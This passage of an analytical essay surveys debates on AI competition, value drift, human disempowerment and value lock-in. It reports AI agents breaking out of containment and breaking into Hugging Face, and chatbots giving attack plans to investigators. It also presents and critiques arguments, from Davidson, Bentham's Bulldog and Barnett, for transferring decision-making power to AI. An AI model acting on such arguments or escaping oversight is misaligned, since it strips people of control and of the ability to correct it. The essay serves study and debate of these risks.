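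Its weakest part is the assumption that the future must be evolutionary if all three conditions fail. Competition might be too loose to determine much, as Alexander's critics believe, or it might lead somewhere people would have chosen anyway. If competition has only an even chance of prevailing when all three conditions fail, the illustrative figure falls from 29% to about 15%. Neither figure means that human values will probably be lost, but Assadi wants to show only that ruling out the possibility would be a serious mistake, and a 15% chance is enough to show that.

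### Races that nobody wants and rivals who want to race

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates three things that usually go together: labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values concern. When parents hire a guard to protect their children at night, the guard does the work, the parents' love directs it, and the children benefit. The parents don't have to be good at guarding. In the same way, people might compete very badly as workers while AI systems competed very successfully on their behalf.

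Human values could still be at a disadvantage in two ways. It may be harder to build AI that pursues what people care about than AI that pursues something easy to measure, such as clicks. This is the technical problem of alignment. The values themselves may also make it harder to compete, even when AI is perfectly aligned. If two companies have AI systems that do exactly what their owners want, but only one owner forbids lying in negotiations, that owner's company may lose contracts to the other.

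Carlsmith thinks that writers on this subject, including Alexander, often fail to distinguish two kinds of competition. The first is a negative-sum race, like the one between the bakeries, which leaves every competitor worse off than some available alternative. Two groups racing to settle space could be in one too. If each burns half of everything it reaches to travel faster, and they end up with equal territory, each has a quarter of the total left to use. If they agree to go slowly, each has half. Both sides want this agreement, but they need a way to ensure that it is kept. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them do so.

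The other kind of competition involves the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can copy whatever their rivals do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, brought the term into discussions of AI from the mathematics of games. A group that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can gather resources in exactly the same way as a group that wants to fill it with paper clips, and the two differ only in how they eventually use those resources.

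The assumption fails against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning an entire galaxy would get them to the next one 1% sooner, locusts would burn it. Any group that wanted to use the galaxy for something, even making paper clips, would refuse. A group that copied the locusts might keep up with them, but it would burn the resources it needed for its own goals.

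An agreement works only if all the parties prefer its outcome. The bakers can agree to close on Sundays because they all prefer a free Sunday. But if one of them loved baking on Sundays more than anything else, the others could offer him nothing by closing. They would have to pay him, which would add to his resources, or get the town to force him to close. Locusts are like that baker. They might agree to avoid a war that would slow their growth, but they have no reason to spare a galaxy for its own sake, because they want it only as fuel.

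Less exotic rivals could also have an advantage. People with good values may have to protect fragile human bodies, which a rival could do without. They may also spend money to make sure that their successors share their values, or take time to check whether a profitable strategy causes suffering. A competitor that skips this check saves time, even if it would be horrified to learn that the strategy causes suffering.

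Carlsmith admits that his argument is slightly unfair. He can pick the most dangerous rival from all possible sets of values, and it's possible that nobody will ever build a locust. But locusts could also develop gradually. For example, a foundation that exists to pay for hospitals might promote the managers who increase its endowment the most. After several decades, the people who most dislike spending money may be in charge, and the foundation may be very rich but build few hospitals. Nobody would have intended this, and an investor looking only at the endowment would think the foundation was doing well.

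### What it costs to spend anything

A small handicap adds up quickly. In the earlier example of people's share of the economy, owners who spent a fifth of their returns went from half of all capital to about 14% in a century, because the other owners reinvested everything. Call the two groups the spenders, whose wealth grows by 8% a year, and the savers, whose wealth grows by 10%. After *t* years the spenders' share of the total is

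1.08^*t* / (1.08^*t* + 1.10^*t*).

After 250 years this is about 1%, although the spenders have been getting richer the whole time.

The result depends heavily on how the spenders' consumption changes over time. Under the rule above, it grows with their wealth. They could instead consume the same amount every year as in the first, or consume nothing for the first century.

| What the spenders do | Their wealth after 100 years, compared with the start | Their share of the total |
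|---|---|---|
| Consume a fifth of their return every year | 2,200 times | 14% |
| Consume the same amount every year as in the first | 11,000 times | 44% |
| Consume nothing for 100 years | 13,800 times | 50% |

In the middle row, a group that only wants to keep its members at their original standard of living falls slightly behind at first, but its share then settles at about 44% because the fixed cost soon becomes trivial. Protecting fragile human bodies is not much of a handicap in this example. The spenders lose most of their share because they let their standard of living rise with their wealth.

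The last row illustrates the strategy-stealing assumption. The spenders imitate the savers completely until it is safe to stop, then use half of everything for whatever they value. One drawback is that people alive today would get nothing. Another is that the group has to remember what it was saving for, and after a century of rewarding thrift it may have forgotten, like the foundation that stopped building hospitals.

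To know whether it was safe to stop, people would need to know whether holdings can be defended. Against the spenders who consume a fifth of their return from the start, the savers would have enough wealth to win after 60 years if an attacker needs three times the defender's wealth, after about 125 years if it needs ten times as much, and after about 375 years if it needs 1,000 times as much. As long as both groups keep growing, a fixed advantage for defenders only delays the point at which they can be defeated.

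But growth of 10% a year can't continue for long, since it would multiply wealth by more than 10^41 in a thousand years. If growth ended after a century because there was nothing left to claim, the savers would be about six times as rich as the spenders. That would not be enough to overcome a tenfold defensive advantage, so the spenders could keep their 14% of the wealth for as long as the advantage lasted. If attackers needed only three times the wealth, the savers could have taken all of the spenders' wealth decades earlier. With the same difference in growth rates, the spenders could therefore be permanently secure or lose everything, depending on military technology that nobody has yet invented.

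One reader of Carlsmith's argument puts the chance that defence will have the advantage in space at around 80%, and concludes that we would lose about a fifth of the future's value by leaving locusts completely alone. Carlsmith is struck by how confident people are that defence will have the advantage. Some caution seems right, because nobody has fought a war between stars, and an attacker might be able to set off a chain reaction that destroys far more than the attacker could capture.

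What the spenders want also matters. 14% of an enormous economy is far more than they need to live well and raise children among friends, but if they think the best future contains as many happy lives as possible, they have lost most of what they cared about. Many arguments about competition assume this second kind of goal. People with more modest hopes have less to fear from slow growth alone.

### The danger in limiting competition

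Since no agreement would satisfy a locust, Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require preventing such agents from arising or becoming powerful. That could mean banning certain kinds of mind and limiting how fast anyone may reproduce, settle space or build weapons. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him.

Whoever enforced the limits would have great power and little to fear from rivals. The economist Bryan Caplan has warned that a totalitarian world government could be unusually stable, because its subjects would have no better country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Competition often keeps bad governments in check, and a world without it would need another way to do that. Assadi suggests that encouraging coordination may be more promising than encouraging world government,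 though coordination wouldn't solve the problem of rivals who don't want to join.

Deliberate effort might also achieve little. Assadi measures the value of an attempt by how much it lowers the probability of a bad evolutionary future. People who think that competition has always overpowered human decisions have the most reason to fear such a future, but their view also implies that a decision to prevent it would fail. People who think that decisions matter more have less reason to fear it and more reason to expect that an attempt would help.

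Limits on competition are worth their risks only if the competitive world would be bad. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined an extreme case in which digital minds lose consciousness because it does not help them work. Such a world could be full of activity with no one there to enjoy it. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but does not think it is certain. Even minds that sought only to spread would have to build spacecraft and solve new problems, and they would be conscious if every mind clever enough to reflect on itself is conscious. He finds it harder to believe that competition would preserve beauty or concern for the weak.

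### Whether competition could produce values worth having

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful, because competition produced human values. Our ancestors lived close to subsistence for nearly all their history and still came to love their friends. If harsh competition always destroyed such feelings, we would not expect them to have evolved.

Millidge first questions whether competition makes everything the same. Plankton live in fairly uniform water and compete for the same light, yet the ocean contains many species of them. A species that is very good at one thing has less energy for others. When a species becomes common, parasites and predators that specialise in it also do better, which helps its rarer competitors. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. A single type of locust might meet similar resistance, as other agents learned to exploit its weaknesses or joined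 forces against it. However, variety alone does not make a future good, since an ocean with thousands of species of plankton would not be an acceptable replacement for human civilisation.

Millidge argues that many human values are useful in competition. An animal that feels affection keeps its allies, and they help it when it is in trouble. Curiosity leads animals to explore, which sometimes benefits them. Anger makes them punish cheats, and envy leads a group to resist any member who becomes too powerful. Human societies later built more abstract values, such as honour and justice, that helped large numbers of people to cooperate. Liberalism lets people who disagree about religion trade and work together, and he notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He expects that a large society of AI systems might invent something similar, and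 it would have a head start because AI systems learn about human values from human writing.

His claim depends on several conditions. Agents must gain from dealing with each other, meet repeatedly, and remember who cheated, and none can be strong enough to ignore the rest. They must also be unable to work out the best action case by case. A person who can't calculate whether each possible theft would benefit them is better off with a rule against stealing, but an AI system that could calculate this might have no use for the rule.

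This last condition raises doubts about which values competition would select. Two companies may deal honestly for twenty years because it is profitable and stop when one goes bankrupt, whereas a friend keeps visiting after you have lost your money. Competition rewards cooperation, and in humans it seems to have also produced care for one's allies, perhaps because our ancestors could not foresee every situation in which an ally would be useful. Agents with more foresight could get the benefits of friendship without caring about anyone.

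Competition may reward genuine loyalty. People look for partners who will stay loyal even when it is against their interests, and loyalty is hard to fake for a lifetime, so those who really feel it may attract better allies. If AI systems could examine each other's workings, faking would be harder still, and a system genuinely committed to its partners might be very successful. This is probably the best reason to think that something like real friendship could survive among machines, though it doesn't show that such friendship would extend to anyone else.

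### Whom those values would protect

Suppose that helping someone costs *c* now and that, with probability *w*, they will later return a benefit worth *b*. Helping pays when

*w* × *b* > *c*.

If a neighbour's help in a crisis would be worth 100 to you and there is a one in five chance that you will need it, it is worth putting up to 20 worth of effort into favours for that neighbour. Any favour for somebody who can never offer anything in return is a loss, however small. Competition that rewards only this kind of exchange would produce warm relations among people who can help each other, but would leave out everyone else. If AI can do all work better than people can, people without property would be among those left out.

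Human beings help those who can't repay them, even in hard conditions. One of the Neanderthals found in Shanidar Cave, in Iraq, lived for years with a withered arm and was probably blind in one eye, and many archaeologists think others must have looked after him. So kindness to the weak can survive competition. But the usual explanations for this kindness apply poorly to relations between machines and people.

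Relatives share genes, which explains much of the care that parents and siblings provide, but AI systems have no human relatives. Anyone can fall ill or grow old, so a custom of caring for the sick also insures the healthy, but an AI system will never become a frail human and doesn't need that insurance. Kindness can improve a person's reputation, but only among observers who admire kindness to the people being helped. Some kindness may be a feeling that extends beyond its original purpose, as when someone spends thousands of pounds on surgery for an old cat. That kind of generosity lasts only while it uses too few resources to put the giver at a serious competitive disadvantage.

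The insurance argument may be stronger than this suggests. Every AI system will eventually face newer and better ones, so it might want a firm rule that the strong do not take the property of those they have overtaken. People would be the first to benefit from such a rule. But the argument works only if AI systems care what happens to them once they are obsolete, and if they cannot agree on a narrower rule that protects old machines but not humans.

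The way people treat other species is not reassuring. They are devoted to their pets, but raise and kill around 80 billion land animals a year for food, many in very poor conditions. Liberalism has a similar history. In the nineteenth century, Britain extended the vote at home while it ruled India without the consent of most of its people. Values that helped members of a group cooperate were compatible with treating outsiders badly, especially when the outsiders were too weak to resist.

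Millidge largely accepts this point. In reply to critics, he agrees that AI systems could cooperate without involving humans, and he claims only that competition can produce goodness, not that it always does. He suggests that people join the society of machines through devices that connect their brains directly to computers. This would make people partners again if a connected brain could contribute something useful to the machines that they could not produce more cheaply themselves. But a human brain needs food, sleep and about twenty years to mature, while a company could copy a digital mind in minutes.

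## Whether changed values are lost values

Human values could lose out in competition without the world becoming worse. The pessimistic claim is only about changes that people would not endorse, so it matters how values change and who judges the result.

Values can change through reflection, as when someone learns how farms keep pigs, thinks about it and stops eating pork. They can also change through persuasion, whether by good reasons or only a catchy slogan. Selection makes some values more common without changing anyone's mind, because the groups that hold them grow faster. Values can also change through replacement, when the people who hold them die or lose power and people who never held them take over. These processes overlap, since selection often works by replacing people and a good argument can persuade someone by making them reflect.

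### Slavery, arranged marriage and engineered workers

The abolition of slavery involved some of each. Quakers in Philadelphia argued about slaveholding for decades before they barred slaveholders from membership in 1776. British campaigners collected petitions and organised a boycott of sugar. In Haiti enslaved people won their freedom by force, and the American South gave up slavery only after losing a war.

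Reason alone therefore did not end slavery, but abolition could still be progress. Carlsmith points out that people's approval of abolition today is a poor test of this, because nearly everyone is glad that history produced people who share their values. Beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad too. He thinks a better first test is whether the earlier people would have welcomed the change if they had fully understood it.

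Aristotle might have welcomed abolition. He defended slavery partly on the grounds that some people are slaves by nature, a false belief that evidence could have corrected. He also remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, as they now can.

Arranged marriage declined with much less argument. In Japan, roughly 70% of couples who married in the 1930s had an arranged marriage, compared with about 5% in the early 2010s. People moved to cities, earned their own wages and met partners at work, and their ideas about marriage changed too. Some of their grandparents would have disapproved even after hearing the whole story, because they cared more about the family line than about romance. The result is mixed by Carlsmith's test, but the older option is still available, since Japanese couples can ask their families for an introduction.

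Suppose a company could design people who like nothing better than packing boxes for sixteen hours a day. They would approve of their lives, but only because the company made them that way. The company wouldn't have brainwashed them, since they never had any other values. Carlsmith makes this point with a boulder rolling towards a button that will create one person. If you divert it to a button that creates someone with different values, you haven't done anything to the first person's mind.

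This seems wrong because the company chose the workers' values for its own benefit and left them unable to question those values. Even Robin Hanson, the economist who expects competition to return our descendants to subsistence, writes in a 2012 comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion* that we are often revolted by the idea of children so committed to a teaching that they can no longer question it. A worker who loved packing boxes but could notice that it was ruining her back, and stop, would be much less disturbing.

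### Whether descendants need to share our values

Hanson nevertheless thinks that people who fear AI mostly fear the future. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* assumes that human cultures are very flexible, that they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that the pace of that change will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. People might live alongside grandchildren as foreign to them as the people of 1026 are to us, and Hanson thinks this would happen even without AI.

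*AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) argues that AI systems will be our descendants too, because people now shape their descendants' behaviour mostly through culture rather than DNA, and are giving AI systems their habits of friendship, humour, trade and law. The essay compares the fear of AI to a proposal that nobody should ever leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those at home, and argues that there are no two sides to choose between until somebody has left.

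Hanson adds that natural selection does not favour putting your own generation ahead of later ones. But natural selection is a poor guide to what people should value, since it does not favour contraception either. The comparison with settling space also assumes what critics dispute, because settlers on Mars would still be human. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AI trained to fit into human jobs will have values like ours. A confidence trickster, for example, can fit into human society very well without sharing its values.

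Carlsmith also finds a problem in the argument from history. Suppose the ancient Greeks would have been horrified by our values even after careful reflection. Suppose also that, because we are glad they were relaxed about their descendants, we should be just as relaxed about ours. Then we should accept a future that would horrify us even after careful reflection, and it is hard to see why. Anyone who believes Hanson's account of the past seems to have a reason to want more influence over future values.

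Hanson's better argument is about the drawbacks of that influence. To fix the values of all future minds, someone would need enough power to stop every team in the world from creating minds with other values. He also believes that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had seen them coming. If people could now foresee and block each large change, progress would eventually stop.

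How much human values have changed is also uncertain. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes an exchange in which the AI researcher Katja Grace suggests that core values such as happiness have changed little and that people have mostly changed how they pursue them. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness. Aristotle is evidence against this, since he considered *eudaimonia*, usually translated as happiness or flourishing, the highest good.

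Hanson does not welcome every change either. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his warning that cultures with too little variety and competition drift into habits that don't help them survive. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* asks whose problem this is, other than the culture that dies out. Hanson describes it as a problem for all humanity. He seems to care a great deal about whether civilisation continues, and less about which values it has.

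### Whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad

In a January 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, questioned the moral premise. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost much of its relative power in the Industrial Revolution and hardly anyone now regrets this. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. If AI systems have interests, he argued, a peaceful and lawful shift of power towards them might be good in the same way. The morally important distinction would be between minds that can feel and minds that can't, rather than between humans and machines.

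Duvenaud uses the same aristocrats as a warning, because he believes they ended up slightly poorer. The disagreement is partly about whether they did and partly about whose welfare counts. Barnett had already complained, in a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, that the paper's definition of "disempowerment" doesn't distinguish between having a tiny share of the world's income and suffering real harm.

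Another participant asked Barnett what "peacefully and lawfully" could mean once people had lost their influence over force and the law. Barnett answered that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet the law protects us. A later commenter asked whether chimpanzees could ever have made a law that kept people out of their habitat. The people who uphold human law are also roughly equal to one another and need its protection, whereas much stronger AI systems would not need protection from people.

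The comparison has another weakness. Commoners already existed, and many of them suffered under aristocratic rule, so giving them power ended an injustice. The AI systems that might inherit the future mostly don't exist yet, and not building them does them no wrong. Barnett's argument is stronger for AI systems that already exist and can suffer.

Even someone impartial between humans and machines has a reason to be careful. A comment on *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?* reports a rough consensus in AI safety research that human values, though flawed, are a better guide to what is impartially good than values picked at random. AI systems learn from human writing, so their values would not be random, but nobody knows how closely they would resemble ours.

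### Whether AI should make the decisions

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that whether decisions are good for people matters much more than who makes them. He describes humans as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to reliably aligned AI. Letting people overrule such a system might one day look like letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. Handing over decisions could even increase people's effective control, as when a patient who wants to live lets a surgeon operate.

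The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, and wants AI systems to make most important decisions and to revise their own values when they find better moral arguments. Such systems could be kinder, cleverer and faster than any human government. They would first have to meet several conditions, including strong evidence that they are not scheming, skill at philosophy, and success in smaller tasks such as running a company.

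Bentham's Bulldog answers the complaint that handing decisions to AI systems would disenfranchise people by arguing that voters already hand most decisions to representatives. He adds that nearly all future minds may be digital, and a government of humans might ignore them. People could keep the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

The comparison with representatives leaves out elections, which let voters remove someone who has served them badly. Testing an AI system's moral judgment would also be difficult. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. But if a system reached a conclusion that every philosopher rejected, the philosophers could not easily tell whether the conclusion was a discovery or a mistake. Davidson's case is most convincing for reversible decisions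 whose results people can check.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, rejects the whole idea in an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture and published in November 2026. He describes a "silent consensus" that people will inevitably give up their leading role in the world. On this view, companies will remove humans from decisions because humans slow them down, governments will follow, and people will become passengers in a very comfortable car. Some who expect this think it will be good, while others dislike it but can't think of an alternative that would last once machines are far more intelligent than people.

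Ball bases human primacy on what people have already done. They built civilisation, worked out its morals and laws, and wrote its history, so he thinks it is their inheritance and they have a duty to look after it. He does not claim that machines lack real understanding, an argument he expects to look weaker each year. He also argues that he keeps his standing as a citizen even if a neighbour has better judgment, and he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change that.

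Ball's argument from citizenship is stronger than the argument from inheritance, and it answers Davidson's comparison with a ten-year-old. Adults have the right to make their own choices even when an adviser would choose better. But the citizenship argument supports equal standing for humans rather than primacy. If some machines turned out to be persons, they could claim the same standing, and they might soon far outnumber us. The argument from inheritance does try to justify primacy, but an inheritance can be shared, and Ball acknowledges that some will call the machines heirs too, since they have read nearly everything people have written.

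### Letting people choose the change themselves

Duvenaud's reply to those who might welcome a future without human control is that people still in charge could decide to let other beings inherit the world if that really would be good. He tells Wiblin that it would be very strange if we accidentally destroyed ourselves and happened to create a future we would have endorsed. Keeping control therefore preserves a choice that we might otherwise lose permanently.

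He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, at 70–80%. If he thought a future of flourishing competition was good in itself, he would put it at only about 5–10%, and he would then fear a permanent ruler with the wrong values. Most of his pessimism therefore comes from his judgment that the winners of the competition would not be worth having.

Wiblin objects that some things might be good whatever people think of them, in which case machines could create a wonderful future that no human would have chosen. Duvenaud does not believe in such values and considers the case too unlikely to plan for. His reply works fairly well even for someone who does believe in them, if people can still learn. It works less well if people would forever refuse to share power with minds that deserved it. Eight billion people are also not a single agent, so somebody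 would have to decide how they choose.

### How AGI could make values permanent

If people did keep control, they might use it to make their present values permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They call a feature of the future locked in if its outcome was once really uncertain but very few possibilities remain. Human extinction is one example. They are especially concerned about global value lock-in, in which everyone powerful holds values from a narrow range and is very unlikely ever to adopt others.

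To last, an institution would first have to preserve its aims. We can read the Bible, but we can't ask its writers what they think of genetic engineering. With AGI, an institution could store an entire mind that understood its founders' wishes and consult it about each new problem. Copies would protect that mind from damage. If each of three copies independently has a 1% chance of an error at the same place, the chance that most of them are wrong there is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%.

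The institution would also need staff who stayed loyal to its aims. AI workers might change as they learned, so it could regularly reset them, or run an unchanged copy of the original mind to check their decisions. Finally, it would need to survive its enemies. If it already dominated the world, it could watch everyone closely enough to stop them building a rival. Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that an institution could preserve information and, if dominant, defend itself. They are less sure that AI systems could stay loyal, and they argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely.

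States have never been nearly this stable, but AGI could remove many of the causes of their instability. A government that ruled the whole world would face no foreign invaders. Soldiers could not join a coup if machines had replaced them. Stored minds would not die of old age, so power would not pass to successors with other ideas. New technology has also changed values. Farming, for example, probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would end if there were nothing important left to invent.

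Lock-in can also happen gradually. A government might want stability for a few decades, then extend it as its methods improved. If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand.

This makes it dangerous to protect today's values too well. If Athens had locked in its values in the time of Aristotle, slavery might have lasted for millions of years. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be very suspicious if ours were the first society without terrible moral errors, and suggests that neglecting the suffering of wild animals may be one of ours. Yet some stability may be necessary to protect human rights, or to stop someone else from locking in worse values.

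Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is much better than fixing the answers in advance, but it doesn't fully avoid the problem. Athens was a democracy in which women, slaves and most foreigners had no vote. If its citizens had made their voting rules permanent, they could have believed they were staying open to change while excluding most of the people who had a reason to change those rules.

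### Whether a pleasant future is good enough

In the essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity could survive and prosper but still miss most of what it might have achieved. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) develops this argument against Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly every future is either excellent or close to worthless, but following it can lead to bad choices if many futures lie in between.

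Suppose that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also be more authoritarian and make the future 5% less valuable. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the value of the future if we do, with subscript 0 for doing nothing and 1 for creating the government. The change in expected value is

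(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

If the future is worth 100 without the government, the expected net gain from having it is 0.01 × 100 − 1 × 5, or −4. Bostrom's rule counts only the first term, so it favors the government.

MacAskill's argument depends on two premises. The first is that the best futures are a narrow target, so a society can easily miss them. The second is that societies that miss at first will not reliably correct their aim.

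Disagreements about population show why the target might be narrow. Totalists want the largest possible sum of welfare. Critical-level theorists think that an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose that level is 10, and compare two worlds:

| World | Total welfare | Value on the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people with welfare of 5 each | 5,000 | −5,000 |
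| 10 people with welfare of 100 each | 1,000 | 900 |

A totalist thinks the first world is five times as good as the second, while a critical-level theorist would rather have no people than the first world. Whichever is right, a civilisation that confidently followed the other view could lose most of the possible value or do great harm. Bentham's Bulldog guesses, on little more than intuition, that if there is a correct moral theory, a future that nobody deliberately steered would contain less than 1% of the value of the best one.

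Many people would reject the premise. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to live as they like on a restored Earth or elsewhere. Hardly anyone would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. If there is an upper limit to how good a future can be, and this utopia is close to it, the target is much wider than MacAskill thinks. But even common-sense utopia requires that animals and digital minds suffer very little, so a world of happy people who kept billions of suffering machines would not qualify.

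Stein-Perlman took the opposite view of a similar case in *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk* (2021). He imagined ten billion years of near-perfect life on Earth, on the condition that people never use anything outside the solar system, and thought that wiser versions of ourselves might call this the greatest catastrophe ever. He has since said that he no longer endorses the essay. One reader doubted that people would settle for such a future, since most visions of humanity's future include expansion into space.

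The second premise concerns moral convergence. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies with the case of an immortal dictator who might discover what is good and not care, or avoid finding out because he suspected that the knowledge would change him. A less extreme society could fail in the same ways, or be unable to undo what an earlier generation had decided.

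An economic argument for convergence starts from the fact that luxuries become less satisfying as people get richer. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 20√*x* + *y*, where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on doing good. Beyond the first 100 units, another unit spent on themselves adds less than a unit spent on doing good. Someone with 100 units would spend everything on themselves, but someone with 10,000 would spend 99% on doing good. In a very rich future, even weakly moral people might therefore devote most of their wealth to moral ends.

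But some selfish desires don't fade with wealth. A person may want to live as long as possible or own as many stars as they can, and if many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who spend their fortunes on moral ends may also be wrong about what is good, and might, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

The case against convergence is more convincing than the case for a narrow target because it doesn't require accepting a particular theory of value. It requires only that people can become very rich and remain wrong about morality. Even someone who would be satisfied with common-sense utopia has reason to worry about this, since a prosperous society could mistreat animals or digital minds indefinitely while most of its citizens thought things were going well.

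## Whether ordinary adaptation would be enough

Societies have corrected many harms without extraordinary measures. American drivers began buying leaded petrol in 1923, and within two years several workers who made the additive had died of lead poisoning. Scientists took decades to establish that the exhaust was also damaging children's brains. Regulators began reducing the lead in the 1970s and banned it from road vehicles in 1996. They used ordinary rules and lawsuits, but these came too late to protect people who had grown up breathing the fumes.

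People who expect AI to go the same way rely on four premises:

1. People will see the harm in time to act.
2. The people it hurts will still have the power to respond.
3. Their responses will keep pace with the technology.
4. They will be able to reverse mistakes.

Ordinary adaptation corrects a harm only if all four premises hold for that harm. The people harmed by leaded fuel could vote, and the country could change fuels, but it took decades to see the harm and decades more to respond. AI will probably cause several kinds of harm, and the premises may hold for some but not others.

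### Seeing the harm in time

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptical computer scientists used to expect plenty of warning before an AI takeover. They said AI agents would first break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI would solve famous mathematical problems. All of this has now happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and this autumn AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Aaronson complains that many people who once named these events as the time to panic now name other events.

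Some people may have good reasons not to be alarmed, since a proof harms nobody and the break-in did limited damage. But if people stop counting a sign as alarming once it appears, visible warnings will not make them act.

Ordinary institutions find some dangers before anyone gets hurt. Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) describes how investigators from the US Government Accountability Office posed as would-be attackers and got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid. The law is less effective at making companies disclose what has gone wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds important limits in the European duty to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Two earlier incidents, at the software library RubyGems in May 2026 and an Australian government health portal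 in June, became known only after the Hugging Face incident.

People will probably notice accidents and attacks involving AI in time to respond. They are much less likely to notice a gradual loss of skill or influence, the harm that worries Kulveit and colleagues most. An essay in Social Europe compares AI to performance-enhancing drugs, which help athletes at once and harm them later. Its author expects the side effects of AI to take much longer to appear, by which time people will have lost the understanding that comes from doing intellectual work themselves. The evidence so far supports this worry. Users in Sharma and colleagues' study tended to approve of harmful conversations unless they noticed the harm, and economists still disagree about whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring.

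### Protest and the feedback that resists harm

Pessimists may also underestimate how people will react to the harms they do see. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines two scenarios of slow catastrophe, Kulveit and colleagues' and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. He finds that the many feedback loops in both scenarios only make things worse. For example, unemployment weakens workers politically, which lets companies replace more of them. Feedback can also counteract a change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. Jedlička argues that societies have many such corrective mechanisms, and that leaving them out makes a smooth slide into disempowerment look more likely than it is.

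One of these mechanisms is reinterpretation. People respond to what they believe is happening, which is why a sound bank can fail when its customers expect it to. If the public blames AI for layoffs, a movement against AI can grow even if bad business decisions caused them. Another mechanism is organised protest, such as the 2023 strike in which the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds, so some could learn from others' mistakes.

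Jedlička also expects open political conflict. People who work for AI companies or depend on them for a living might form a bloc to defend the technology, while people who have lost work or autonomy might form one against it. If enough people act because they expect superintelligence, they could change the course of AI development before superintelligence arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", and it would make the prediction of a technological singularity partly self-defeating.

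Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures on the economy, the state and culture reinforce each other, so people who try to use one system to repair another will find that the one they are relying on has weakened too. Suppose that translators who have lost their jobs campaign for a tax on AI. They need money, but they no longer earn any. They need politicians to listen, but AI companies pay more of the taxes and can afford more lobbyists. They also need to persuade the public, which gets much of its news and advice from AI systems. If the campaign fails, the next one starts with less money, less political influence and less public support. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that an automated security force could contain a revolt.

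This answer is convincing about a late stage of the process, but it applies much less to an early one. Today the translators still have savings, votes and newspapers, and much of the public agrees with them. Resistance therefore has its best chance before most of the harm has happened, which brings back the question of whether people can see the harm coming.

Resistance can also be violent. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but the machines stayed in use. The government sent some 12,000 troops against the Luddites, made machine-breaking punishable by death and hanged some of the leaders. Farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success, because many farmers were slow to bring the machines back. Even so, the courts transported hundreds of rioters to Australia. Jedlička warns that a failed revolt can strengthen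 the order it attacks and delay change for decades.

His critique is therefore a better argument against the prediction that people will drift into powerlessness than for the claim that ordinary adaptation would be enough. A revolt, or a mass movement strong enough to redirect a whole industry before the worst harm arrives, might itself count as an extraordinary intervention. Even if Kulveit and colleagues are wrong about the drift, the pessimistic conditional could still be true, because it says only what happens without such an intervention.

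### Whether voters can still get their way

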